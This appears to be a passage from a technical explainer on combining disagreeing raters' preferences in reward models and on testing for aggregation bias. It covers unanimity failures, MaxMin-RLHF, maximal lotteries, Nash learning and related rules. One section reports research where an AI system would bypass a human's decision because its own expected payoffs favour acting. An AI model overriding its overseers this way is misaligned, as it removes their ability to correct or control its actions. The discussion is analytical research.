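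The unanimous pair pushes the weights toward ranking M+ above M, but the two responses differ by only a few points. Changing the weights enough to put M+ ahead would also change the much larger gaps between the other responses and increase the total loss. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes such a pair as lying in a weak direction of the overall fit. The reversed gap is small in this example. With β = 10, a language model that had written M and M+ equally often would, after further training, write M about 10 per cent more often than M+.

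This failure cannot occur with only three responses. If they do not lie on a line in feature space, a weighted sum of features can give them any reward differences, so the guarantee for unrestricted rewards applies. If they do lie on a line, raters who agree on one pair agree on all three pairs.

### Richer reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward model is made more flexible by using polynomials of any fixed degree. Their example for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the size of the weights is suitably limited. They conjecture that this result extends to deeper networks and transformers.

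These deliberately constructed worst cases show that no fixed model size removes the risk, but they don't show that the failure is common. For any fixed set of responses, a flexible enough model can give each one its own reward, which restores the guarantee. The failure is therefore most plausible when a small model scores many responses.

Richer features also reveal more disagreement. A model that cannot detect caveats may give A and B the same reward, whereas one that can detect them must assign the caveats a value. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One comes from features that cannot distinguish responses, and the other from preferences that no single score can reproduce, such as cycles. Adding features reduces the first part and can increase the second.

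In the experiments, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Extra features cannot make the best possible fit worse, since a model can give them no weight. The rise in the total with more features must come from how the models were limited or fitted, for example from having too little data. The decomposition therefore does not justify leaving caveats out of the reward model's input.

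### Training on unanimous pairs alone

Dropping contested pairs leaves A's place in the ranking arbitrary, but it prevents the reversal of M and M+. Suppose each rater's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features the reward model uses. Then any one rater's weights rank every unanimous pair correctly. Multiplying those weights by a large enough number widens the reward gaps and brings the total logistic loss on these pairs arbitrarily close to zero.

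If a model reverses a pair or gives both responses the same reward, that pair alone adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. So if the summed loss over all the unanimous pairs is below log 2, the model has not reversed any of them. For 1,000 pairs, this threshold corresponds to an average loss of about 0.0007 per pair. Developers can also count the reversed pairs directly. Under this assumption, training on unanimous pairs alone can always bring that count to zero.

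A strong penalty on large weights can prevent this. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with one rater and three responses in which limiting the length of the weight vector to 1 reverses one of the rater's preferences. The limited weights fit the two comparisons with large feature differences but get the one with a small difference wrong.

Hollender and Kraiczy propose keeping the contested pairs and changing the mix of comparisons. They prove that linear rewards respect unanimity if at least two raters have different weights and the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Filtering cannot offer this guarantee, which covers every possible pair, including those outside the training data.

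Developers can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its own length. In the example, this alone puts M+ back above M. Balancing the directions is much harder with thousands of features, and Hollender and Kraiczy do not say how many comparisons it would take. If the lengths vary, unanimity can fail even when the directions are perfectly balanced.

Both guarantees assume that weighted sums of the features can reproduce each rater's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption by adding a separate correction to each response's reward. They find the smallest total correction that makes the rewards respect all unanimous pairs and as many majority preferences as possible. The corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so rewards for new responses depend on the weights alone and can still violate unanimity. A second version of their method penalises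 such violations. On a dataset of human judgements, it produced 16 per cent fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

A reward model trained only on pairs where all raters agree can still contradict their unanimous preference on a new pair. Suppose all raters want clear answers and differ only slightly over length, but in every unanimous training pair the clearer response is also much longer. A model can fit these pairs perfectly by rewarding length alone. It will then score a long, muddled answer above a short, clear one, although every rater would choose the clear one.

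A reward model trained without the contested pairs can still rank them as a minority of raters did. In the example with J and K, the only unanimous pair is M+ over M, whose features differ by 1 point of directness and 4 of caution. Training on that pair from zero weights makes the weight on caution four times the weight on directness. The model then ranks the responses M+, M, K, J, as raters 4 and 5 did, so it sides with this minority on all five contested pairs.

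## Choosing an output when the ranking is incomplete

A reward set can leave A, the bare figure, unranked against B, the answer with caveats. A user who asks about the painkiller still needs a reply, so developers need another rule for choosing between A and B.

### Best and maximal responses

In Sen's terms, A and B are both maximal because no response ranks above either of them. No response is optimal, or best, because A is unranked against the other three.

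If the ordering is transitive, a finite set of responses always contains a maximal one, meaning one that no other response outranks. A developer can find one by starting with any response and repeatedly moving to a higher-ranked one. This process never returns to an earlier response, so it must stop, and it can only stop at a maximal one. If there is also a best response, every maximal response is exactly as good as it, and developers can use any of them.

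Maximality is a weak reason to choose an option. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang imagines a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each does better on some objective, so an algorithm that removes only options beaten on every objective keeps both. The algorithm also treats two equally good options the same as two incomparable ones.

Benavoli and colleagues describe a narrower rule that keeps a response only if at least one reward function ranks it first. This rule keeps both A and B. Suppose every rater ranks E, a brief answer with a single caveat, between A and B. E is maximal, so the wider rule keeps it, but the narrower rule removes it because no rater ranks it first. The wider rule is therefore better for developers who want to keep compromises.

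Eckersley lists what an agent could do when its options are unranked: do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, treat the options as equal, look for a clearly better one, or do research to break the tie. He considers none of these ideal. Looking for a better option is more promising for language models than for elections, because a model can write new answers. If all five raters preferred some new answer to both A and B, the dispute over those two would no longer matter. No such answer exists if some raters object to any warning and others object to leaving it out.

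Without one, the choice depends on the rule.

| Rule | Output in the painkiller example | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the worst-off rater | B | How badly each rater does |
| Use a maximal lottery | A | The majority on each pair |
| Sample raters' first choices | A 60% of the time, B 40% | The share of raters behind each response |
| Offer both | A and B | The user |
| Change only with unanimous approval | A if the model starts from A, otherwise B | The starting point |

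### Protecting the worst-off rater

One rule picks the response whose lowest score from any rater is highest. As in the Borda score, a response gets one point from each rater for every rival that rater ranks below it. B gets at least 2 points from every rater, while A gets 0 from raters 4 and 5, so the rule picks B.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this idea to training. As *MPO* (2025) describes it, the method uses several reward models, each capturing different preferences, and trains the policy on whichever reward is doing worst. Leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the objective is

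max over π of [min over k of E[r_k(x, y)]]

where r_k is the reward model for group k.

This objective depends on each group's average reward over many replies, so its solution can be a mixture of outputs. Suppose the rewards equal the points above. If the model writes A with probability a and B otherwise, raters 1, 2 and 3 average 2 + a, and raters 4 and 5 average 3(1 − a). The lower of these averages is highest when a is one quarter, where every rater averages 2.25. The model then writes A in a quarter of its replies, even though raters 4 and 5 think A is dangerous.

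*MPO* also relates this method to training on a weighted sum of the rewards. The max-min solution corresponds to the weights that make the highest achievable sum as low as possible. In this example, the weights are three quarters for the first group and one quarter for the second, which give A and B the same total of 2.25. The weights depend only on the rewards, not on how many people are in each group.

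The later work tries to produce such mixtures with less computation, and *MPO* does this by combining policies that have already been trained. This is possible in principle because the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards is a weighted geometric average of the policies trained on each reward alone. Developers can therefore change the weights without retraining everything.

Protecting the worst-off raters again requires comparing different people's scores. Adding 10 to all of raters 4 and 5's Bradley-Terry rewards would not change their predicted choices, but it would make raters 1, 2 and 3 the worst off whatever the response, so the rule would pick A. Counting points avoids this problem but makes the result depend on C and D. If developers remove those two responses, A and B each get 0 points from at least one rater, and the rule cannot choose between them.

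The rule can also let one careless rater decide the winner. If a sixth rater ranks B last, B's lowest score falls to 0, the same as A's and D's. C then wins with the highest minimum, 1 point, although the other five raters all prefer B to C.

Developers also need to know which raters belong to the same group. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that methods of this kind generally assume the groups are known, but real datasets often don't record them.

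### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the majority votes. Write M(y, y′) for the share of raters who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p(y) such that

Σ p(y) · M(y, y′) ≥ 0 for every response y′

On average, a response drawn from the lottery does at least as well as any fixed alternative. Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with the idea and Fishburn with developing it systematically.

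In the painkiller example, A has a margin of 0.2 over each of the others. Any lottery that sometimes picked another response would lose to A on average, so the only maximal lottery always picks A, however small its majority. Kim and colleagues note that if two responses are almost tied, a tiny change in the votes can switch the lottery from always picking one to always picking the other.

The lottery randomizes among responses when majority preferences form a cycle. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X by equal margins, each response has a probability of one third. If the margins are unequal, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

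This can produce odd results. Suppose five raters rank three responses as follows.

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 5 | Z | Y | X |

Each majority in the cycle is 3–2, so the lottery picks each response with probability one third. If rater 5 then changes her mind and puts X above Y, X beats Y by 4–1, a margin of 0.6, while the other two margins remain 0.2. The lottery now picks Z 60 per cent of the time and X and Y 20 per cent each, so X has become less likely because a rater moved it up. Kim and colleagues list this violation of monotonicity among the differences between maximal lotteries and the Borda rule.

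Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards a maximal lottery. It replaces the reward model with a model of P(y ≻ y′), the chance that a rater prefers one response to another, and looks for the policy

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π′. Developers approximate this policy through self-play, training the model against its own earlier versions.

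They usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which can change the winner. With a penalty of strength τ, the final policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ)

where P(y ≻ π) is the chance that a rater prefers y to a response drawn from π. Suppose the original model writes the four painkiller responses equally often. With τ = 1, the trained model writes B 31 per cent of the time and A 27 per cent. With τ = 0.1, it writes A 59 per cent of the time and B 33 per cent. A strong penalty keeps C and D common, and B beats them unanimously. As the penalty weakens, they become rare, and A's 3–2 majority over B matters more.

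Without the penalty, adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect how the lottery chooses between the other responses, which is an advantage over pooled labels. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery, however similar they are to the original.

### Sampling, offering several answers and asking

Developers can avoid always following a narrow majority by drawing a rater at random and using her first choice, a rule social choice theorists call random dictatorship. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, the rule produces A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. It also limits manipulation, since a group cannot raise its influence above its share of the raters by misreporting its preferences.

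Comparisons do not always reveal raters' first choices, because different sets of rankings can produce the same vote shares, as in the earlier example with ensembles. Kim and colleagues therefore use the comparisons to work out which shares of first choices are possible, then choose a policy close to those shares. Raters who rank a response first also prefer it to each rival, so its share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest vote share against any rival. In the painkiller example, this limits A to 60 per cent, B to 40 per cent, and C and D to zero. These limits add up to 100 per cent, so A's share must be exactly 60 per cent and B's 40 per cent. The method also has a setting that lets developers balance proportionality against choosing the response that a majority prefers to each rival.

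Random dictatorship uses only each rater's first choice, so it never produces the compromise answer E. It also gives different safety information to users who ask the same question. Wang thinks a coin toss is appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, but not for deciding whether to fight the Nazis or care for one's mother, as a student of Sartre's had to. If raters 4 and 5 are right that the bare figure is dangerous, the painkiller question is closer to the student's choice.

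Halpern and colleagues mention other ways to use several reward functions. The system can show users a range of answers, combine the answers into a consensus statement, or select the policy that best matches a user's stated preference. In the painkiller example, showing A and B together means everyone sees the caveats, which is close to choosing B. Asking first whether the user wants safety information would avoid that, but raters 4 and 5 may object to anyone receiving A, even on request. Matching answers to users can also reinforce their existing views.

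### Changing the model only with unanimous approval

Developers could instead keep the model's output unless a replacement gets a higher reward from at least one function in the reward set and a lower reward from none. In the painkiller reward set, the first function ranks A first and the second ranks it last.

| Current response | Permitted replacements |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | None |
| C | B |
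| D | B or C |

Both functions score B higher than C, but the second does not score A higher than C. A model that starts from B, C or D therefore ends at B if developers test every replacement, and one that starts from A stays at A. Each change is an improvement for every rater, so by transitivity the final response is never worse than the first.

The final output can also depend on the order in which developers test replacements. Suppose the model starts from a useless answer that all five raters rank below both A and B. The model moves to the first of these two that developers test, and stays there.

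A real model produces a mixture of responses. Suppose it starts with 50 per cent A, 20 per cent B, 20 per cent C and 10 per cent D. The raters all approve of replacing C and D with B, so the model ends up producing A and B equally often. The share of A hasn't changed, so the earlier objection that unanimity favours whatever the model already does still applies.

Comparing averages is a weaker test than comparing individual replacements. Suppose the two functions give points as before, and the model always writes C. Switching to A one third of the time and B the rest raises the first function's average from 1 to 2.33 and leaves the second's at 2, so the change passes, even though raters 4 and 5 would get their least preferred answer in a third of replies. If the second function gave A −10 instead of 0, its ranking would be the same, but the test would permit A at most one time in thirteen.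 Using averages therefore makes the result depend again on how strongly people prefer one response to another.

### When to defer to a human

Both people and training algorithms can use unanimous approval. Benavoli and colleagues study an AI system that helps a human who values options by several standards. The system can carry out a new option x, keep the existing option o, or defer to the human. If it defers, she accepts x if she judges it better than o and otherwise keeps o.

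Each action's payoff is a list of values, one for each of her standards. One action dominates another if its list is better by the standards taken together, without trading one standard off against another. The table gives the result, which is their Proposition 5.

| | System knows her values | System is uncertain about her values |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges without error | Deferring is never dominated | Deferring is never dominated |
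| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is always dominated | Depends on the case |

The result assumes that the system's only aim is to serve the human's values, that deferring costs nothing, and that her errors are normally distributed noise in each value. Benavoli and colleagues also restrict it to cases where x is better than o or o is better than x. In those cases, a human who makes no errors always picks the better option, so deferring is at least as good as either alternative. If she sometimes makes errors and the system already knows which option is better, it does better by choosing that option itself.

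The result can fail when neither option is better than the other. Suppose o is worth 0 by both of the human's standards, and the system thinks x is equally likely to be worth (3, −1) or (−1, 3). She would reject x in either case because it is worse than o by one standard, so deferring to her gives (0, 0). Carrying out x gives (1, 1) on average, which is better by both standards. A system that compares average payoffs would therefore bypass her even though she makes no errors. Developers might want incomplete preferences for cases like this.

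In the version with only one standard, Benavoli and colleagues show that a system certain of the human's values never defers if communication carries even a small penalty. They also ran 1,000 simulations with no such penalty, giving the system 30 noisy preferences in each. Deferring was never the best action for a system that kept only its single best estimate of the human's values, as a standard neural network would. Developers who want a system to defer therefore need it to represent its uncertainty about what people want, as well as the gaps in people's preferences.

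With five raters, developers must also decide which human to ask. Rater 1 would choose A and rater 4 would choose B, so deferring to either gives that rater the final say. Wang adds that keeping a human in the loop is insufficient in many settings where AI agents make decisions. For example, a self-driving car's planning system selects a trajectory at every time step.

### Sequences of choices that end badly

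The best-known objection to incomplete preferences is that a series of acceptable choices can lead to a worse result. Suppose a system will accept any response that doesn't rank below its current one. Starting from B, it may switch to A and then to D, because A is unranked against both. Each switch follows the rule, but the system ends up with D when all five raters prefer B.

Decision theorists use such sequences to argue that rational preferences must be complete. In versions called money pumps, the agent also pays for some of the swaps. The loss can be frequent. If each round offers the system one of the other three responses at random, and it accepts whenever the rule allows, its current response will be C or D a quarter of the time in the long run.

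Under unanimous approval, the system rejects any change that is not an improvement. It therefore stays at B when offered A and never reaches D. This prevents the loss, but the starting point then determines the outcome.

A less restrictive option is for the system to remember the responses it has already had and never switch to one that ranks below any of them. It may move from B to A, but must then refuse C and D. Its choices therefore depend on its history, since a system that began at A would still be free to accept D. Developers also have to keep a record of the earlier responses. If they train a model in several rounds and compare each version only with the one before, they can lose an improvement that everyone wanted.

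Planning ahead also works. If a system has advance information that it will be offered A and then D, it can predict that the sequence ends with an option ranked below B, and choose another plan. Having this information in advance is often unrealistic.

Some defenders also reply that incomplete preferences permit the bad sequence without requiring it. This may show that a person with such preferences isn't irrational, but a system that makes millions of choices will sometimes follow the bad sequence unless another rule prevents it.

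The problem doesn't arise if the system considers all its options together, since C and D are not maximal when B is available. The system can also consider them in batches, as long as it carries every maximal response forward. Choosing from one batch first and adding the rest later then gives the same result as choosing from everything at once, a property called path independence that Benavoli and colleagues treat as a minimal requirement of rational choice. If the system arbitrarily keeps only A from a batch containing A and B, it no longer has B to rule out C in the next batch.

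### How optimisation fills the gaps

Ordinary training does not check this. It makes an output more likely whenever the reward model scores it higher, even if no rater's judgement supports the difference. In the earlier example with features, developers dropped the contested pairs, and B's lead over A then equalled the weight on caveats, which the painkiller data did not determine. If one run of reward-model training happens to set that weight at 0.3, training a model against it with β = 10 multiplies the odds of B against A by about 20, and if another run sets it at −0.3, the odds fall by the same factor. The two resulting models' odds of writing B rather than A would differ by a factor of about 400, although both learned from the same judgements.

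Weaker optimisation reduces this drift, but also the improvements that everyone wants. Giving A and B equal rewards keeps the odds between them unchanged, but this is also a choice. Suppose strong training removes nearly all of C and D from the model that began with 50 per cent A, 20 per cent B, 20 per cent C and 10 per cent D. If A has the same reward as B, the model ends with 71 per cent A and 29 per cent B. If A instead has the same reward as C, A almost disappears as well, whereas the unanimous-approval rule gave A 50 per cent.

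All five raters prefer output B to output C, but their shared ordering doesn't rank A against either. Training any policy to produce B more often relative to C must also change how often it produces A relative to B, C, or both, because the odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C. The shared ordering gives developers no reason to prefer one of these changes to another.

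## Testing a trained reward model for aggregation bias

A trained reward model's scores don't show why it ranks B, the answer with caveats, above A, the bare figure. The raters may have preferred B, votes about C and D may have decided the order, or the training data may not have determined it. Developers can narrow down the cause by testing the model on pairs that several people have judged.

### The test set

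The test needs each rater's answers recorded separately. Developers should hold out whole prompts rather than individual pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref's 10,461 pairs come from 5,323 prompts, so a random split of the pairs would put many prompts in both the training and test sets.

Developers then sort the pairs into three groups. A pair is contested if each response has at least one rater who prefers it. An uncontested pair is tied if most raters call it a tie. The remaining pairs count as unanimous, since at least half the raters prefer one response and nobody prefers the other. Repeating some of the questions shows how many contested pairs are due to careless mistakes.

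Published datasets may no longer contain the rater disagreement needed for the test. For HelpSteer3, for example, Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar scores for each pair. New raters from the same pool as the training raters are not ideal either, because the test will miss any group absent from that pool.

Language models are a poor substitute for the raters. When Zhang and colleagues had one compare MultiPref responses using a standard evaluation prompt, it picked a winner about as often for contested pairs (73.8 per cent) as for agreed pairs (73.1 per cent), and it did so for 42.6 per cent of ties. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts they could find in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language model. In 21 cases, the responses differed over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the one that complied. A test set labelled this way would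 treat one side of the dispute as correct.

### Why accuracy hides the bias

Developers usually measure how often a reward model ranks a pair the same way most raters did. *ResponseRank* does this on MultiPref and ignores ties, which make up 26 per cent of the labels.

Measuring accuracy against majority labels cannot reveal their bias, because the test applies the same majority rule. In the painkiller example, the majority ranking A, B, C, D scores 100 per cent. The pooled ranking B, A, C, D differs on one of the six pairs and scores 83 per cent. Scoring against individual votes still favours the majority ranking, by 80 per cent to 77, because siding with the majority on a pair always matches the most votes.

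Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. A model that gives A a 51 per cent chance of beating B scores the same as one that gives it 99 per cent. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that is 60 per cent confident about a 60–40 split is more valuable than one that is falsely certain.

Checking a model's confidence against majority labels favours overconfident predictions. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a probability of 0.62 to the label that 62 per cent of people chose. The usual calibration measure counts this as underconfident because it treats the majority label as certain. Similarly, if 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, a prediction of 0.95 for A has a squared error of 0.0025 against the majority label, while the correct prediction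 of 0.6 has an error of 0.16. Against the vote share, the errors are 0.1225 and zero.

### Checks on the finished model

The simplest check is to measure the share of unanimous pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to the raters. A few reversals may occur because the raters happened to be unrepresentative. If the population splits 60–40, five random raters will all choose the less popular response about 1 per cent of the time. Developers can show the reversed pairs to more people to rule this out.

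If the new raters confirm the unanimous preference, retraining the model on only the unanimous pairs can help find the cause of the reversals. Reversals that disappear probably came from the contested pairs, as with M and M+ in the earlier example. Those that remain suggest that the model has too little data or relies on a superficial feature such as length.

Developers should next compare reward gaps by averaging |r(y) − r(y′)| over the contested pairs and dividing the result by the average over the unanimous pairs. A ratio near 1 means further training will push the language model about as hard towards one answer in a contested pair as towards an answer every rater prefers. The ordinary reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested had this fault.

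Some reward models predict an average and a spread for each reward. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Developers should therefore divide each pair's gap in average reward by its combined spread, √(s² + s′²), before comparing pairs.

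A third check compares the predicted preference, σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with the share of raters who chose y. The following numbers are invented.

| Pair | Raters choosing y, out of five | Predicted preference for y | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.95 | 0.1225 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.90 | 0.2500 |

On average, the model predicts that 92.5 per cent of raters will choose y, but only 75 per cent do. It is as confident about the two contested pairs as about the two unanimous ones. A prediction of 0.95 for a 60–40 split overstates the raters' agreement and makes the policy far more one-sided than they were.

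The mean squared error is 0.096, but part of this comes from having only five raters. Halpern and colleagues show that even a model that predicts the population's split exactly has some error when tested against a small panel. For a pair with n raters, this error averages p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of the population that prefers y. Developers can estimate it with q(1 − q)/(n − 1), where q is the share of the panel that prefers y. The estimate averages 0.03 over the four pairs. Subtracting it leaves 0.066, and the square root of that gives a typical error of about 26 percentage points. The correction is reliable only when averaged over many pairs, so a real test needs hundreds of them.

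A model can also have the right average confidence without detecting where raters disagree. If it predicted 0.75 for all four pairs, its average would be exactly right and its mean squared error would fall to 0.068. Comparing reward gaps would reveal the problem, because the gaps would be the same for unanimous and contested pairs.

### Checks that need retraining

Retraining can change some rankings even when the data stay the same, so developers should refit the model several times with different random seeds and count how many test pairs change order. This count is the baseline for the next two checks.

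To check whether a reward model is sensitive to duplicates, developers add paraphrases of some responses to the training data. Each paraphrase gets the original's votes against other responses and a tie against the original. They then refit the model and count how many pairs of original responses change order. If the count is well above the baseline, the rewards depend on how often each answer appeared in the data. With pooled labels, seven paraphrases of A were enough to move A above B.

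Developers can also refit the model without one rater or group. Since this leaves less data, the result needs to be compared with a refit that drops the same number of labels at random. If leaving out a group changes nothing, its votes had no influence, as with raters 4 and 5 under majority labels. If leaving out one person changes many rankings, that person has too much influence. With pooled labels, leaving out rater 4 alone removes B's lead, since A and B then have 9 points each.

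A quicker check is to measure how often the finished model agrees with each rater. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, did this for models that detect sexism in Arabic. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with two raters on 83 to 85 per cent of the Moroccan comments and with the third on 73 per cent. The third rater labelled 35 per cent of comments sexist, while the other two labelled 53 to 54 per cent sexist. The gap in agreement may therefore reflect the model's tendency to label too many comments sexist rather than a closer match with the other two raters' views.

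### Comparing a reward set with the raters

Developers can check whether a trained reward set leaves the right pairs unranked by comparing how often its members disagree on test pairs with how often the raters disagree. In this invented example, five reward functions and five raters each ranked the same 200 pairs.

| | Raters disagree | Raters agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions disagree | 30 | 50 | 80 |
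| Reward functions agree | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The reward functions disagree among themselves on 40 per cent of pairs, the same share as the raters. But they disagree on 38 per cent of the pairs where the raters disagree and 42 per cent of the pairs where the raters agree. The functions' disagreement therefore doesn't predict where the raters disagree, and developers need to check individual pairs as well as the overall shares.

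The set ranks pairs it should have left open if its functions disagree less often than the raters, and it leaves undisputed pairs unranked if they disagree more often. The comparison is fair only if there are as many functions as raters, because a larger group is more likely to include a disagreement.

### What different labels cost classifiers

Several studies from 2026 compare majority labels with methods that keep the individual votes. They concern classifiers, which assign images or texts to categories, so their results may not carry over to reward models.

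In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with many people's votes on which of ten kinds of object each one shows. They trained an image classifier on 80 per cent of the photographs, tested it on the rest, and repeated the main comparison ten times.

| Training labels | Loss against people's votes | Accuracy | Correlation with disagreement |
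|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Majority vote with label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Vote shares | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
| One random vote per image, redrawn each round | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.39 |

The loss is lower when the classifier's probabilities are closer to the votes. The last column shows how well the classifier's uncertainty about an image tracks people's disagreement about it. Accuracy differed little, but training on vote shares instead of majority labels reduced the loss by 30 per cent.

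Label smoothing slightly lowers the certainty assigned to every majority label without using any minority votes. It achieved nearly half of that reduction but also lowered the correlation with disagreement, so the classifier became less overconfident but no better at identifying the images people disagree about.

Using one random vote at a time worked as well as using the vote shares directly, so keeping the disagreement doesn't require a special loss function. With only five votes per image, using single random votes worked slightly better, with a loss of 0.560 compared with 0.586. Both losses are lower than the one for majority labels in the main comparison.

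Singh and colleagues also found that vote shares brought predictions closer to people's votes, in tests on images, politeness ratings and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. They report an average improvement of 32 per cent in KL divergence, but their results for the three datasets work out at 32, 13 and 16 per cent, an average of about 20. Accuracy rose on one dataset and was essentially unchanged on the other two.

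Results were less encouraging for HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained one text classifier on majority labels and another on vote shares. A third classifier had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and its predictions averaged those outputs. The last column below gives each classifier's average confidence when it was wrong about a post that raters had split between hateful and offensive.

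| Training labels | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate output for each rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot solve the problem and that developers must change how they collect labels. But they measure accuracy against the majority label even on disputed posts, where three other raters might well have produced a different majority. Any classifier should therefore score worse on those posts. The third classifier's lower confidence is also hard to interpret. Some of its outputs had as few as 50 training posts, so averaging the outputs may have lowered its confidence on every post. The paper describes the extension to reward models as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

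Bazaid and Zubiaga separated contested comments from unanimous ones. Their dataset has 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects. Three native speakers labelled each comment, and they disagreed on 34 per cent of them. Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned two Arabic language models on each dialect and on all three together, which gave eight comparisons between vote shares and majority labels.

Training on vote shares brought predictions closer to the raters' split on contested comments in seven of the eight comparisons, but moved predictions further from it on unanimous comments in six. Performance against majority labels did not clearly change. This pattern would occur if training on vote shares simply made all predictions less extreme. The models were also only slightly better than a simple word-frequency baseline at picking out contested comments, with AUROC scores of 0.60 to 0.66 compared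 with 0.59 to 0.60.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) suggests that developers can get much of this benefit without using vote shares. A classifier of cyberbullying comments, trained on majority labels, had a squared-error score of 0.294 against the raters' votes. Adjusting its probabilities with a formula fitted to majority labels reduced the score to 0.164, close to the 0.155 for a model trained on vote shares. Shrinking every reward gap in a similar way could correct a reward model's overconfidence, but it would not change the ranking.

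### Results on preference data

Fang and colleagues made the same comparison with reward models. They trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on either vote shares or majority labels, then tested them on RewardBench and PPE-P. RewardBench consists mainly of pairs with a clearly better response, while PPE-P uses people's votes between chatbot answers. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted preference, so lower is better.

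| Training data | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority labels | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, vote shares | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority labels | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Vote shares gave better results in three of the four comparisons. The exception was MultiPref on RewardBench, where majority labels may have helped because a decisive prediction is usually right when one response is clearly better. Neither benchmark separates contested pairs from agreed ones, so the results don't show whether the improvement on PPE-P came with worse results on unanimous pairs, as it did for the Arabic comments.

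Fang and colleagues also used the MultiPref reward models to train a small language model. Its answers soon got worse when the reward model had been trained on majority labels. Using a reward model trained on vote shares delayed this decline, although the two reward models had done about equally well at picking the best of several answers. A larger reward model scored the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether raters in the minority would have preferred those produced with the vote-share model.

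### Which check exposes which bias

The table shows where to look first for each method's bias. If the test set contains only comparisons, none of these checks measures how strongly the outvoted raters object.

| Method | Bias | Who loses | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | Treats a narrow majority as unanimous | Raters who are regularly outvoted | Compare predictions with vote shares, or refit without the outvoted group |
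| Averaged scores | Gives more weight to raters who use a wide range of scores | Raters who avoid extreme scores | Refit without one rater or group |
| Pooled labels | Lets the mix of other responses affect the order of two responses | Raters whose preferred response wins the direct comparison but ranks lower | Refit after adding near-duplicates |
| Agreed pairs only | Ranks contested pairs without using the raters' views on them | Anyone with a view on a contested pair | Compare reward gaps on contested and unanimous pairs |
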